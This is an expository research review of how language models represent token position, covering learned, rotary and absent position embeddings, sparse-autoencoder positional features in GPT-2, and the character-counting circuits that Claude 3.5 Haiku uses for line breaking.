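The helix explanation applies only to models with a table of position vectors, which most current language models don't have. GPT-3 kept GPT-2's learned table, but *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) lists rotary embeddings (RoPE) for PaLM, Llama and Gemma. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. An MLP neuron reads only from the residual stream, and neither RoPE nor ALiBi adds anything to it. A neuron in one of these models can therefore respond to position only if attention has already written position-dependent information there.

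### Language models trained with no position information

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models without any position embeddings. The models could get information about order only from the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. They measured prediction error as perplexity, where a perplexity of 13 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

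A 1.3-billion-parameter model without position embeddings reached a perplexity of 13.10 on varied English text, compared with 13.05 for learned position embeddings and 12.51 for ALiBi. The gap between no embeddings and learned ones was about as small in models a tenth of the size.

The models did use word order. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen token, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. To look for absolute position, they trained a probe for each layer to predict which of 1,024 positions a token's vector came from. In the model without position embeddings, the probe was no better than chance at the first layer but could estimate position within four layers. By the middle of the network, it was about as accurate as in the model with learned position embeddings. Its predictions were precise near the start of the input and became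 less precise further on.

The same approach failed for an encoder, in which every token attends to every other. Its perplexity on hidden words was 147 without position embeddings and 4.06 with learned ones. Haviv and colleagues therefore conjectured that the causal mask supplies positional information, because it lets a model estimate how many tokens come before the current one.

### How attention can count tokens

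Suppose that every input begins with a BOS token and that one attention head spreads its attention evenly. The token at position $t$ attends to $t$ tokens, so BOS gets a weight of $1/t$. If a neuron's input weights match the vector that the head copies from BOS, the neuron's input is roughly

$$z_t = \frac{c}{t} + b.$$

With $c = 1$ and $b = -0.01$, a ReLU neuron fires up to position 99 and stays off afterwards. Because $1/t$ only decreases, a neuron that takes it as input can switch only once.

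This signal is imprecise at late positions. If differences between texts change the weight on BOS by 0.001, the neuron's switching point moves by about $0.001\,t^2$ positions. That is a tenth of a position at token 10, 10 positions at token 100, and 1,000 positions at token 1,000.

Training can improve on even attention. If a head gives BOS $K$ times the weight it gives any other token, the share going to BOS is $K/(K+t-1)$. For $K = 500$, this share falls to one half at token 501. The same disturbance moves the switching point there by only two positions, compared with about 250 under even attention. Heads with different values of $K$ could measure position over different ranges of the input.

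A transformer can encode position even without BOS or any training. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) fed random vectors into a transformer with frozen random weights. A probe could estimate each vector's position, and its estimates improved as they added layers.

The explanation is that an average of many unrelated vectors is shorter than an average of a few, because their entries partly cancel. Chi and colleagues derived the variance of each entry of the attention output at position $t$:

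$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{t},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. For their values, 768 and 0.02, the variance is 0.094 at the first token, 0.0094 at the tenth and 0.00018 at the 512th. Layer normalization removes differences in overall length, but not the whole signal. The token's own embedding doesn't shrink with $t$, so the proportions of the mixture still change. In a model they trained on ordinary text, the lowest layer kept this pattern, while higher layers departed from it.

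Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, object that this account doesn't explain how a transformer could infer a variance from a single vector. MLP neurons could be one way. For example, a neuron that fires when its input exceeds 0.3, and whose input at token $t$ is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{t}$, would fire on 38% of texts at the first token, 7% at token 25 and 0.1% at token 100. This is a loosely tuned positional neuron, and a neuron in a later layer could get a sharper signal by adding up hundreds of them.

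Attention that favors some tokens over others also makes the average output vary with position. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that with perfectly even attention, the output averaged over many texts is the same at every position, provided that the tokens being averaged have the same mean everywhere. Suppose instead that a head attends almost entirely to full stops once one has appeared, and that 5% of tokens are full stops. The chance that one has appeared is 5% at the first token, 40% at the tenth, 92% at the 50th and over 99% at the 100th, so the mean output climbs quickly and then levels off. Dong and colleagues simulated a head that favors certain tokens and got a curve of this shape both with RoPE and with no position embeddings.

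The causal mask can also supply information about relative position. Kim and colleagues analysed a transformer with no learned weights and unrelated input tokens. After one attention layer, each token's vector includes a share of its predecessors' vectors. Their formula then gives token 10 an attention score of 0.106 with token 9 but only 0.068 with token 1, before the softmax. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without position embeddings, and its second layer favored nearby tokens too. The preference was much stronger than the formula predicts because the learned weights amplified it.

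### Retraining a small OPT model without its table

Voita and colleagues suspected that models without position embeddings use positional neurons to encode position. They trained two versions of the 125-million-parameter OPT model for 300,000 batches each, one with the usual learned position embeddings and one without. They trained both on OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data. OpenWebText has 3 billion tokens, while the original OPT was trained on 180 billion.

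The model without a position embedding table developed many strong positional neurons, including step neurons. Unlike the model with a table, it had no oscillatory neurons. The counting account predicts this, since the signals it describes rise or fall steadily.

OPT-125M's position embedding table probably contributes to its waves, even though the table's vectors lack the clear periodic pattern of GPT-2's. Step neurons could in principle combine into a wave without a table, but they didn't in this experiment, although the two models shared an architecture, a dataset and a training length. The evidence is weak because there was only one training run of each kind.

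Voita and colleagues examined the model with absolute position embeddings after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 training batches. It had very strong positional neurons at all three stages, but oscillatory ones only at the last. They concluded that learning absolute position takes longer training. If oscillatory neurons form late even with position embeddings, a model without those embeddings might simply need more than 300,000 batches to develop them.

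The waves may also have been growing before they met the definition. For example, a neuron whose firing frequency swings between 25% and 75% would count as "other" rather than oscillatory. Plotting the firing frequencies of the final oscillatory neurons at the earlier checkpoints would show whether this happened. Multiplying their input weights by the position table at each checkpoint would show whether the table became wavy late or the neurons' input weights aligned with it late.

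### Encoders with rotary embeddings

An encoder has no causal mask, so it can't count the tokens before each one. *Give it Space!* compares three six-layer encoders that represent position differently. One adds a learned vector for each position, one adds a learned bias to attention scores according to distance, and one uses RoPE. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict position, using 400 texts of 512 tokens, and tested it on 100 others. The table gives the share of the variation in position that the probe explained ($R^2$).

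| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute embeddings | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Relative bias | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| RoPE | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The text of *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* gives its last absolute value as 0.34 instead of 0.24. The results for RoPE don't carry over to language models. The researchers chose encoders because encoders can't infer position from a causal mask, and they leave decoders to future work. Their probe was also linear, while Haviv and colleagues' probe had a hidden layer and could detect position encoded along a curve.

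Even in an encoder, RoPE can reveal absolute position if there is a fixed marker to measure from. If BOS is always the first token, a token's distance from BOS is its position. *Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) traces an example in ESM2-8M, a six-layer rotary encoder trained on protein sequences. Proteins usually begin with the amino acid methionine. When Jedryszek and Crook hid the first amino acid of 500 proteins that begin with a different one, the model still predicted methionine for most of them.

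They found that this prediction depends mainly on one attention head in the last layer, which attends almost exclusively to BOS. Disabling it broke the prediction in about 65% of test sequences. To see how the head distinguishes the first position from the others, they copied activations between runs with the hidden amino acid at the start and runs with it further in. Copying the hidden token's vector at the last layer restored the prediction, while copying the BOS vector made little difference. Heads in earlier layers build the hidden token's vector using its rotary distance to BOS. Rotary vision models also measure position from a fixed landmark, the image border.

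RoPE rotates each pair of coordinates at its own speed, so the attention score between BOS and token $t$ is a sum of waves in $t$, with wavelengths from about six tokens to tens of thousands under the usual settings. A head that reads BOS could therefore write a signal that rises and falls with position into the residual stream, where an MLP neuron could pick it up. It is unknown whether trained models do this.

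### Language models with rotary embeddings

Language models such as Llama have both a causal mask and, usually, a BOS token. To find the source of the absolute-position effect in attention scores described earlier, Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from three trained models, which cut the effect to between 9% and 35% of its original size. With the mask, a token's attention weights must sum to one over itself and the tokens before it, so each weight depends on how many there are. The effect fades later in the sequence because distant tokens usually get little weight, so adding more of them hardly changes the other weights. The models weren't trained to run without the mask, so removing it may disturb other computations too, and the researchers treat their estimate of the mask's share as approximate.

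The remaining effect comes from the residual stream, partly from the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so in Llama and Mistral, where it is always BOS, its vector is identical in every text. The vector is also about 14 times as long as a typical token's. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced the BOS embedding in Llama 3.2 3B with a random token's, they removed 40% of the remaining effect on the first five tokens. They could not identify the source of the other 60%. In a smaller Llama model, removing the direction that best predicts position reduced the overall effect by only 3%. Positional information therefore seems to be spread over many directions, and no single neuron has to depend on it strongly.

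Dong and colleagues continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, in several versions, including one with RoPE and one with no position embeddings. They then averaged the residual stream vectors at each position over 32,000 texts, following Song and Zhong. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinctive averages. By the seventh layer, the averages differed across all positions.

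Position information spreads from the start of the text. In a version where tokens could attend only to the 512 tokens before them, the number of positions with a distinctive average grew by about 512 with each layer. Dong and colleagues also removed the position-specific part of the first four tokens from what attention reads. This raised the perplexity of the RoPE version from 6.06 to over 1,000, that of Llama 3 8B to over 1,000, and that of Qwen1.5 7B from 8 to 217. Removing it from tokens 4 to 256 instead raised the RoPE version's perplexity only to 6.11.

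These increases overstate how much the models depend on position. The first token receives a large share of attention in such models, so replacing its unusual vector with an average one could also disrupt much that is unrelated to position. A more direct measure is the change in the average vectors of tokens after the 256th, whose cosine similarity to the originals fell to 0.17 in the RoPE version.

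Rotary models also show signs of absolute position at much longer range. Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Short Data, Long Context*, repeated one block of 2,048 tokens 64 times and ran it through Llama 4 Scout, which alternates rotary layers with layers that have no position information. The vectors for the same token in different blocks became less alike with each layer. Their similarity went up and down as the distance between them grew.

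RoPE alone can't explain this, although Huber and colleagues attribute it to RoPE. RoPE's effect on attention scores depends only on the distance between tokens, so moving a block along the input leaves the scores within it unchanged. If the blocks couldn't attend to one another, they would all have the same vectors, apart from rounding errors. Attention between blocks is a more likely cause, since later blocks have more text before them. The experiment used a single input, so the ups and downs are only a hint that rotary models might contain waves.

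None of these experiments measured MLP neurons. Researchers have found sparse autoencoder features that track position in Gemma 2, a rotary model, but no one has yet surveyed Llama, Gemma or Qwen for positional neurons. Using Dong and colleagues' averages, a researcher could estimate the mean input to every neuron in a layer, at every position, with one matrix multiplication. The estimates would only identify candidates, because these neurons are gated. Each one multiplies two values computed from separate rows of input weights, and the mean of a product isn't the product of the means. The researcher would still have to measure the candidates' tuning curves on real text.

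## What positional features does a sparse autoencoder find in GPT-2?

It is hard to tell whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the right features, because nobody knows in advance which features a model uses. The input to GPT-2's first layer is an exception, since each vector there is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, both from tables that anyone can read. Chughtai and Lau (2024) used this to look for positional features in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, which they call an informal note. They spent a few days on it during a research training program, and it covers one SAE at one point in one model.

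Joseph Bloom trained that SAE and describes it in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. It has 24,576 features, 32 for each of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream. It was trained on 300 million tokens of web text with an L1 penalty on the sum of its feature activations. About 12 features are active on an average token, a fifth of all features are dead, and the reconstruction captures 99.15% of the variance in the input. The training sequences were only 128 tokens long, although GPT-2 accepts 1,024, so training covered only one eighth of the position table.

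### Running the SAE on every possible input

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, so its first layer can receive only 51,463,168 different vectors. Chughtai and Lau generated them by adding every token vector to every position vector.

Write $v_t$ for the vector of token $t$, $p_k$ for the vector of position $k$, and $e$ for a feature's row of encoder weights. The feature's activation is

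$$f(t,k)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e\cdot v_t + e\cdot p_k + \beta\big),$$

where $\beta$ collects the constant offsets. The token and the position contribute separate terms, so 51,281 dot products per feature (one for each token and one for each position) determine its activation on all 51 million inputs.

The mean and standard deviation at each position come from the whole vocabulary, so they have no sampling error. The grid also separates the effect of the first position from that of the special token that often occupies it, because a researcher can put that token at position 60 and any other token at the start. However, many of these token-position pairs never occur in practice.

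After the first attention layer, a token's vector also depends on earlier tokens, so there are too many possible vectors to list. The second token of an input has 2.5 billion and the third has 127 trillion.

Chughtai and Lau expected every feature to respond either to the token or to the position. They described the two groups of features as entirely disjoint in the first version of their post, and as almost entirely disjoint in a later version. They don't expect this separation to hold deeper in the model, because attention mixes token and positional information.

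### About 50 bumps

Chughtai and Lau ranked all 24,576 features by positional score, the peak of the mean tuning curve over the first 128 positions. The scores fall off quickly, and only about 50 features, or 0.2%, seem to be positional. Their tuning curves show that they activate at some positions rather than everywhere. Many have a single bump over neighboring positions, with little variation between tokens, and together the bumps cover all 128 positions.

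Each of the first few positions has its own feature, and sometimes several, while later positions share features. The early features also have higher activations, so they come first when features are ranked by peak activation. The vectors in the position table are also more spread out for early positions than for later ones.

A given token typically activates some features that depend on the token and stay on wherever it appears, along with weaker positional features that turn on and off as its position in the input changes.

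### Why there are fewer features than positions

With 24,576 features available, the SAE could have had one for each of the 128 positions. Adjacent positions have very similar vectors, and Chughtai and Lau argue that the SAE learned fewer positional features because the sparsity penalty discourages it from learning very similar ones.

An L1 penalty applies to total activation and doesn't directly penalize similarity between features. Suppose the position vectors lie on a circle of radius 1, with features spaced evenly around it. Reconstructing a vector that coincides with a feature's direction takes a total activation of 1. Reconstructing a vector halfway between two features takes both of them, and if they are an angle $\theta$ apart, the total is $1/\cos(\theta/2)$. This is 41% more than the minimum with four features, 8% more with eight, 2% with 16, and 0.5% with 32. Each doubling of the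 number of features therefore reduces the penalty, but by only about a quarter as much as the previous doubling.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs of different sizes on points from a circle, with an L1 penalty. The loss kept falling slightly as more features divided up the circle, and levelled off only after dozens of features.

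The encoder also limits how finely an SAE can divide positions. Suppose two neighboring position vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.99, which puts them 0.14 apart. A feature with an activation of 1 at one position and 0 at the next needs an encoder weight vector of length at least 1/0.14, or about 7. Weights that large would also amplify small differences between token vectors along the same direction, so the feature would start to respond to tokens. The first few position vectors are further apart, so a feature can single one out with smaller weights.

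Chughtai and Lau predict that the number of positional features should change in a regular way with the width of the SAE. They suggest GPT-2's position vectors as a test case for feature splitting, where a wider SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Michaud and colleagues model training as a choice about how many features to allocate to each thing in the data, weighted by how often it occurs. If splitting something common into more features keeps reducing the loss, it can take up most of the SAE's features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct things.

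Every token has a position, so position is as common as any feature can be. But only about 50 of the Bloom SAE's features represented position while about 4,900 others were dead, so position features were not crowding out token features. Michaud and colleagues also found that their SAEs stopped dividing a curve early when the vectors varied in length as well as direction. This probably doesn't apply to GPT-2's input, where each position has exactly one vector. Training SAEs of several widths on this input and counting the bumps would test the prediction.

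### Bumps and waves

The sparse autoencoder's positional features have bump-shaped tuning curves, whereas the MLP neurons that other researchers found in GPT-2 have wavy ones. Before the ReLU, though, the features' activations are also close to sinusoidal, because the features and the neurons are computed from the same helix of position vectors.

A feature's threshold turns its wave-shaped input into a bump of activation. If the input peaks at position 64 with a period of 400, and the feature fires only when the wave is above 90% of its height, it fires from position 36 to 92 and nowhere else in the first 128 positions. The sparsity penalty favors a high threshold like this because the penalty is usually smaller for a feature that fires on fewer tokens. GPT-2's training has no similar penalty on MLP neuron activations, so a neuron can stay on for half of each cycle.

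The short training sequences also matter, because 128 tokens cover only part of one turn of the helix. On a 1,024-token input, the feature in this example would fire again around positions 464 and 864.

An SAE trained on full-length inputs would have to handle these repeats, which is difficult with a perfect helix. Because the helix advances steadily along its axis, each crest is higher or lower than the last by the same amount. If the second of three crests is above the threshold, the first or third must be too, so a feature that reads only the helix cannot fire on the middle crest alone. The SAE would need to use the smaller dimensions of the position table or combine features that fire in several places. The single bumps may therefore be partly due to the 128-token limit.

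### What happens after token 128

When Chughtai and Lau extended the tuning curves past position 128, the positional features behaved erratically. Features that normally indicate early positions became active at late ones. The example above shows how this can happen, since training never penalized the crests at 464 and 864.

Token features also become unreliable past the training length. Up to that point their activations on a given token are steady, but afterwards they are noisier, and some features begin to fire on tokens that never activated them before. For example, one feature that should respond to arrows such as "->" also fires on the word fragment "leep" late in the input.

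The formula for a feature's activation explains this. Training keeps the position term $e\cdot p_k$ small in a token feature, but only for the positions in the training data. Suppose a feature fires when its input exceeds 1, and "leep" contributes 0.7. The feature stays off if the position adds 0.02, but fires if an unfamiliar position vector adds 0.4. With more than 24,000 features, many will be close enough to their thresholds for an unfamiliar position to change whether they fire.

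The SAE has no features that can reconstruct the position vectors of late tokens, and those vectors also activate unrelated features. Together, these two errors make the reconstruction worse than a random vector of similar length would be.

Earlier in 2024, other researchers had seen the same breakdown in all of Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs. They ran 100,000 tokens of web text through the model in sequences of 1,024. Reconstruction error and the number of active features followed reasonable trends up to position 128, then both rose sharply. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, its next-token predictions also got worse. The damage was much greater in early layers, and the SAE for the last layer didn't break down until about position 200.

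The position table clearly explains the failure at the model's input, where a vector contains only a token and a position, but it may not explain the failure deeper in the model. Activations there are about ten times as large, so the original position vector is a small part of what a later SAE receives, and one of the researchers doubted that it could cause most of the error.

Chughtai and Lau suggest that a small amount of further training on longer inputs might fix the problem in GPT-2. At the first layer, a researcher could also subtract the known position vector, run an SAE on the token vector alone, and then add the position vector back.

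### SAEs for models with rotary embeddings

Chughtai and Lau add that the length problem may not matter much, because newer models don't use learned position tables. SAEs for Pythia, which has rotary embeddings, don't seem to have it. The evidence at the time was a comparison with an SAE for the smallest Pythia model, whose error didn't jump after the training length. But that SAE's developer had trained it on sequences of varying length, up to 128 tokens, so the two SAEs differed in more than the model they were trained on.

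Later tests support the remark. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, a rotary model, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The researchers tested them on 166 long documents, each cut to 8,192 tokens. Reconstruction error had stopped growing by the last 1,024 tokens, where it was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features had risen from 50 to 55. The documents came from a separate benchmark, so some of the 12% may reflect the kind of text rather than its length. Even so, the decline was mild at eight times the training length, whereas GPT-2's first-layer SAE failed as soon as the input exceeded the length it was trained on.

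Position still affects how well these SAEs work. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports reconstruction error by position for SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, another rotary model. The error is near zero at the start and rises steeply over the first few tokens. It is flat after about 100 tokens for SAEs on attention outputs, peaks around the tenth token and then falls slightly for SAEs on the MLP layer, and levels off more slowly for SAEs on the residual stream.

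Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, offer an explanation for this that doesn't involve position vectors. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of two language models' activations, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, and found that it grows steadily along the input. Activations at later tokens contain information from more context. A standard SAE assumes that the number of active features has the same distribution at every position, so it suits some parts of the input better than others. The small rise from 50 to 55 active features in Llama fits this account. The account can't explain the failure at GPT-2's input, because no attention has happened yet and a vector at position 500 contains no more context than one at position 5.

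### Does a list of bumps explain anything?

Each positional feature can be described accurately in one line, such as "fires from position 36 to 92". Chughtai and Lau point out that 50 of these descriptions still leave out the shape of the position table. The features' directions lie along a curve, and neither the list nor the SAE's full weight matrix describes that curve in a way a person can use. They see the same problem in groups of features that represent cyclic quantities, such as the days of the week.

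Later research has mostly supported this. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of features is active along the whole curve, and their directions span the space that contains it. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, with little overlap. Dilution lies between the two, with many redundant features and no small group that accounts for the curve.

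Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution. For quantities such as years and temperatures, the reconstruction kept improving as they added features, well past the number of dimensions each quantity's curve occupies. Many of the features for years had tuning curves that peaked every ten years, following the last digit, while others followed the decade.

About 50 features divide up a curve that lies mostly in three dimensions, so GPT-2's positional features are clearly not a case of capture. Whether they are shattered or diluted depends on how much neighboring bumps overlap, which Chughtai and Lau did not measure.

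Bhalla and colleagues also argue that many different sets of features can cover the same curve equally well, so two training runs may divide it differently. If so, the number 50 and the edges of the bumps depend on this SAE as much as on GPT-2. An MLP neuron's tuning curve doesn't have this problem, because the neuron is part of the model.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, are less critical of features. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text, and found bump-shaped features there too. They used the features to find the curve, and they see the two as descriptions of the same thing, with the two or three most active features acting as local coordinates. But they say that describing a model through separate features carries a "complexity tax", because it breaks one simple object into many parts with many interactions.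 The geometric description avoids this but takes much more work, and it is hardest to find for concepts that nobody knows how to put on a scale.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues also explain why such curves ripple, and name GPT-2's position vectors as one of the earliest examples. Suppose each vector should resemble its neighbors and be perpendicular to all the others. This is easy with as many dimensions as vectors. With only a few dimensions, the best approximation makes similarity drop below zero at a moderate distance and become positive again further away. In a simulation, they placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and let each one attract its six nearest neighbors on either side and repel the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve.

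Researchers can sometimes recover the curve from the features. Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to group features by how strongly they tend to fire together or exclude each other. This correctly sorted features for colors, days and temperatures, although the test used only three features for each. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions did not work.

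For GPT-2's input, researchers can skip this step because the position table is available. Chughtai and Lau compared the features with the table by marking each feature's peak position on a plot of it. Researchers can also use the table to change a token's apparent position from 10 to 60 exactly, without an SAE, by subtracting $p_{10}$ and adding $p_{60}$. Raising the activation of the feature for positions 36 to 92 would instead mostly push the vector off the curve, a problem that Bhalla and colleagues expect whenever someone adjusts one feature of a group.

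## Can features track position within a sentence, a paragraph or a line?

The positional features in GPT-2's first layer track a token's distance from the start of the input. Distance from a nearer point, such as the start of the sentence or line, is often more useful for predicting the next token. A full stop becomes likely once a sentence has gone on for a while, and a line break becomes likely once a line is nearly full, wherever the sentence or line falls in the document.

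### Sentences and paragraphs in Gemma 2

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* sorts the frequently firing features that track position in Gemma 2 2B into three kinds. Sentence trackers follow the distance from the last full stop, paragraph trackers the distance from the last newline, and context trackers the distance from the start of the input. A feature counts as a tracker if the projection of the residual stream onto its direction has a rank correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 with one of these distances.

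The researchers used the projection because it keeps weak signals that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) would set to zero. For example, suppose a projection falls steadily from 10 at the first token of a sentence to 0 at the twentieth, and the SAE's cutoff is 6. The feature's activation is zero from the ninth token on, while the projection keeps changing with position. A high correlation between projection and position therefore shows that the model carries a position signal along that direction, but the feature's own activation may follow position less closely.

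Sentence and paragraph trackers occur mostly before layer 10, while context trackers occur throughout the model. One sentence tracker in layer 5 activates most strongly at the beginnings of sentences, and even more strongly when the sentence introduces a paragraph's topic, so it responds to more than position.

The sentence and paragraph classes also overlap. Features that correlate strongly with the distance from the last full stop tend to correlate strongly with the distance from the last newline. Some overlap is unavoidable because the two distances are themselves correlated, at about $1/m$ in paragraphs of $m$ equally long sentences. A perfect sentence tracker would therefore have a correlation of 0.2 with paragraph position if every paragraph had five sentences, and 0.5, enough to pass the cutoff, if every paragraph had two. The researchers label features that pass both tests as sentence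 trackers.

They also checked whether a paragraph tracker responds only to the newline token. When they inserted extra newlines into a text for formatting, a paragraph tracker in layer 5 was unaffected by them and kept tracking the real paragraphs. Distance from the last newline is therefore only a proxy for what this feature tracks. The researchers show only this one example and don't report how many paragraph trackers behave the same way.

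They suggest that these features fire so often because position is always relevant. A model needs information about how far it is into a sentence to predict a full stop, so it may store that information along a fixed direction at every token. They didn't test this by removing the features and checking whether the model predicted full stops less accurately.

### Counting characters in a line

Emails, court rulings and scanned articles often contain a newline at the end of every line, only for layout. A feature that tracks position in a paragraph but ignores these newlines does not help predict them. To predict them, a model has to know how many characters the current line has, how wide the lines are, and how long the next word is. None of this is explicit in the input, which consists of tokens of varying length.

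Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. By the third line, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width. In their main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the last line has 42 so far. The next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit because it needs ten more characters, including its space and full stop, and the model gives a newline a probability of 0.79.

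A feature's tuning curve over position in the line is its mean activation at each character count. In a dictionary of 10 million features, trained with a relative of the SAE called a crosscoder, ten had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Each of the ten fires over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and two are active for most counts.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular stretch of a straight track. Features for higher counts also cover wider ranges, so the model represents late positions in a line less precisely than early ones. Similarly, people and animals distinguish 5 from 10 more easily than 105 from 110.

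The ten features approximate a continuous curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. In these six dimensions the averages trace a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three. Reconstructing the averages from the ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

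A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The model may still store the count along a curve, because a linear probe also predicts well when the curve drifts steadily in one direction. A separate set of probes, one for each count, had a typical error of 5 characters, which is consistent with the features' wide ranges.

Dictionaries of different sizes contained features with very similar ranges. This is evidence against Bhalla and colleagues' general concern that each training run may divide a curve differently. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line acts as an anchor, since every line has a position near zero. The larger set of features is slightly less tidy than the ten curves. Three features cover roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one fires at every line width, another fires more on wide lines, and the third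 fires more near the end of the line. Averaging by character count alone hides these differences.

### How attention builds the count

The number of characters so far in a line depends on all the tokens since the last newline, so the model has to use attention to compute it. Each token's embedding contains information about the token's length. Five attention heads in the first layer combine these lengths into an estimate of the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers raise the $R^2$ to 0.97.

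Each of these heads attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. One head attends to the newline for about four tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so during this stretch its output favors character counts around 16. After that, the current token must be further along the line, so the head's output favors larger counts, adjusted for whether the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Each head gives only a coarse estimate, but several heads that switch at different points give a finer one, and their combined outputs form the curve.

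This mechanism may explain why the ranges widen. If token lengths vary independently, the error in a character count based on average token length grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so an estimate near 120 characters would be about twice as uncertain as one near 30.

Gurnee and colleagues found that attention affects the count representation four times as much as the MLP layers do, and they left the MLP layers out of their analysis. The study therefore provides little evidence about which individual MLP neurons, if any, track the count.

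### How the model compares the count with the line width

A newline token has its own features, which encode the length of the line it ends. An attention head at a later token can compare this length $k$ with the current count $i$. Attention weights depend on dot products, so this comparison requires a dot product that reflects the difference $k - i$.

A model couldn't use a dot product to work out how many characters remain in a line if it stored the character count $i$ and the line width $k$ as one-dimensional representations, because the dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$. A count of 40 in a 50-character line and a count of 20 in a 100-character line would both give 2,000, although 10 characters remain in the first line and 80 in the second.

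On a circle, the comparison becomes easy. Place count $i$ at angle $\omega i$ and width $k$ at angle $\omega k$, and let the head's weights rotate the count forward by a fixed angle $\omega\varepsilon$. The dot product is then proportional to

$$\cos\big(\omega(k-i-\varepsilon)\big),$$

which peaks when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width of the line. The actual curve has more dimensions than a circle, but the same idea applies, because a set of waves of different frequencies describes the curve almost as well as PCA does.

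Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they call boundary heads, that compare the number of characters in the current line with the line width. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the directions for count and width peaks at only about 0.25, when the two numbers are equal. One boundary head's weights transform these directions so that their similarity peaks at almost 1, where the count is slightly below the width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline just before the line is full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

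One boundary head isn't enough, because even the strongest would give similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model uses about three in a layer, each with a different offset, and their combined outputs separate all the relevant distances. Two components capture 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. This representation needs fewer dimensions than that of the character count because it covers a smaller range.

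The last step compares the space left on the line with the length of the next word. Near the end of the network, the model represents these two quantities in almost perpendicular sets of directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from the cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary distinguished tokens that precede a newline from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some late features fire only when the likely next word is too long for the remaining space, and they raise the probability of a newline. Others fire when the word just fits and lower that probability.

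### What happened when researchers changed the count

In one of three tests of the account, Gurnee and colleagues removed the main count directions from one early layer and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. The count directions therefore matter mainly for predicting line breaks in this text.

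They also replaced the count with a different one. In the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the true count of 42 and added the average for another count $c$:

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

They did this for the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers, keeping the earlier token's count six characters behind. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activations that holds the count changed whether the model predicted a newline. The same kind of substitution also worked for the number of characters remaining. This is stronger evidence than the removal because its effect on the prediction depends on the count, but the researchers report it for only one prompt.

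In records of code changes, the string "@@" marks a place where a line's content effectively begins, and some of the heads that normally attend to the previous newline attend to "@@" instead. In a final test, Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, which disrupted the newline prediction. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the newline's probability only moderately, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. The few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly symbols from code, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

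These experiments are strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the count in deciding where to break lines. They do not explain some steps, including how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

### Line breaking in open models

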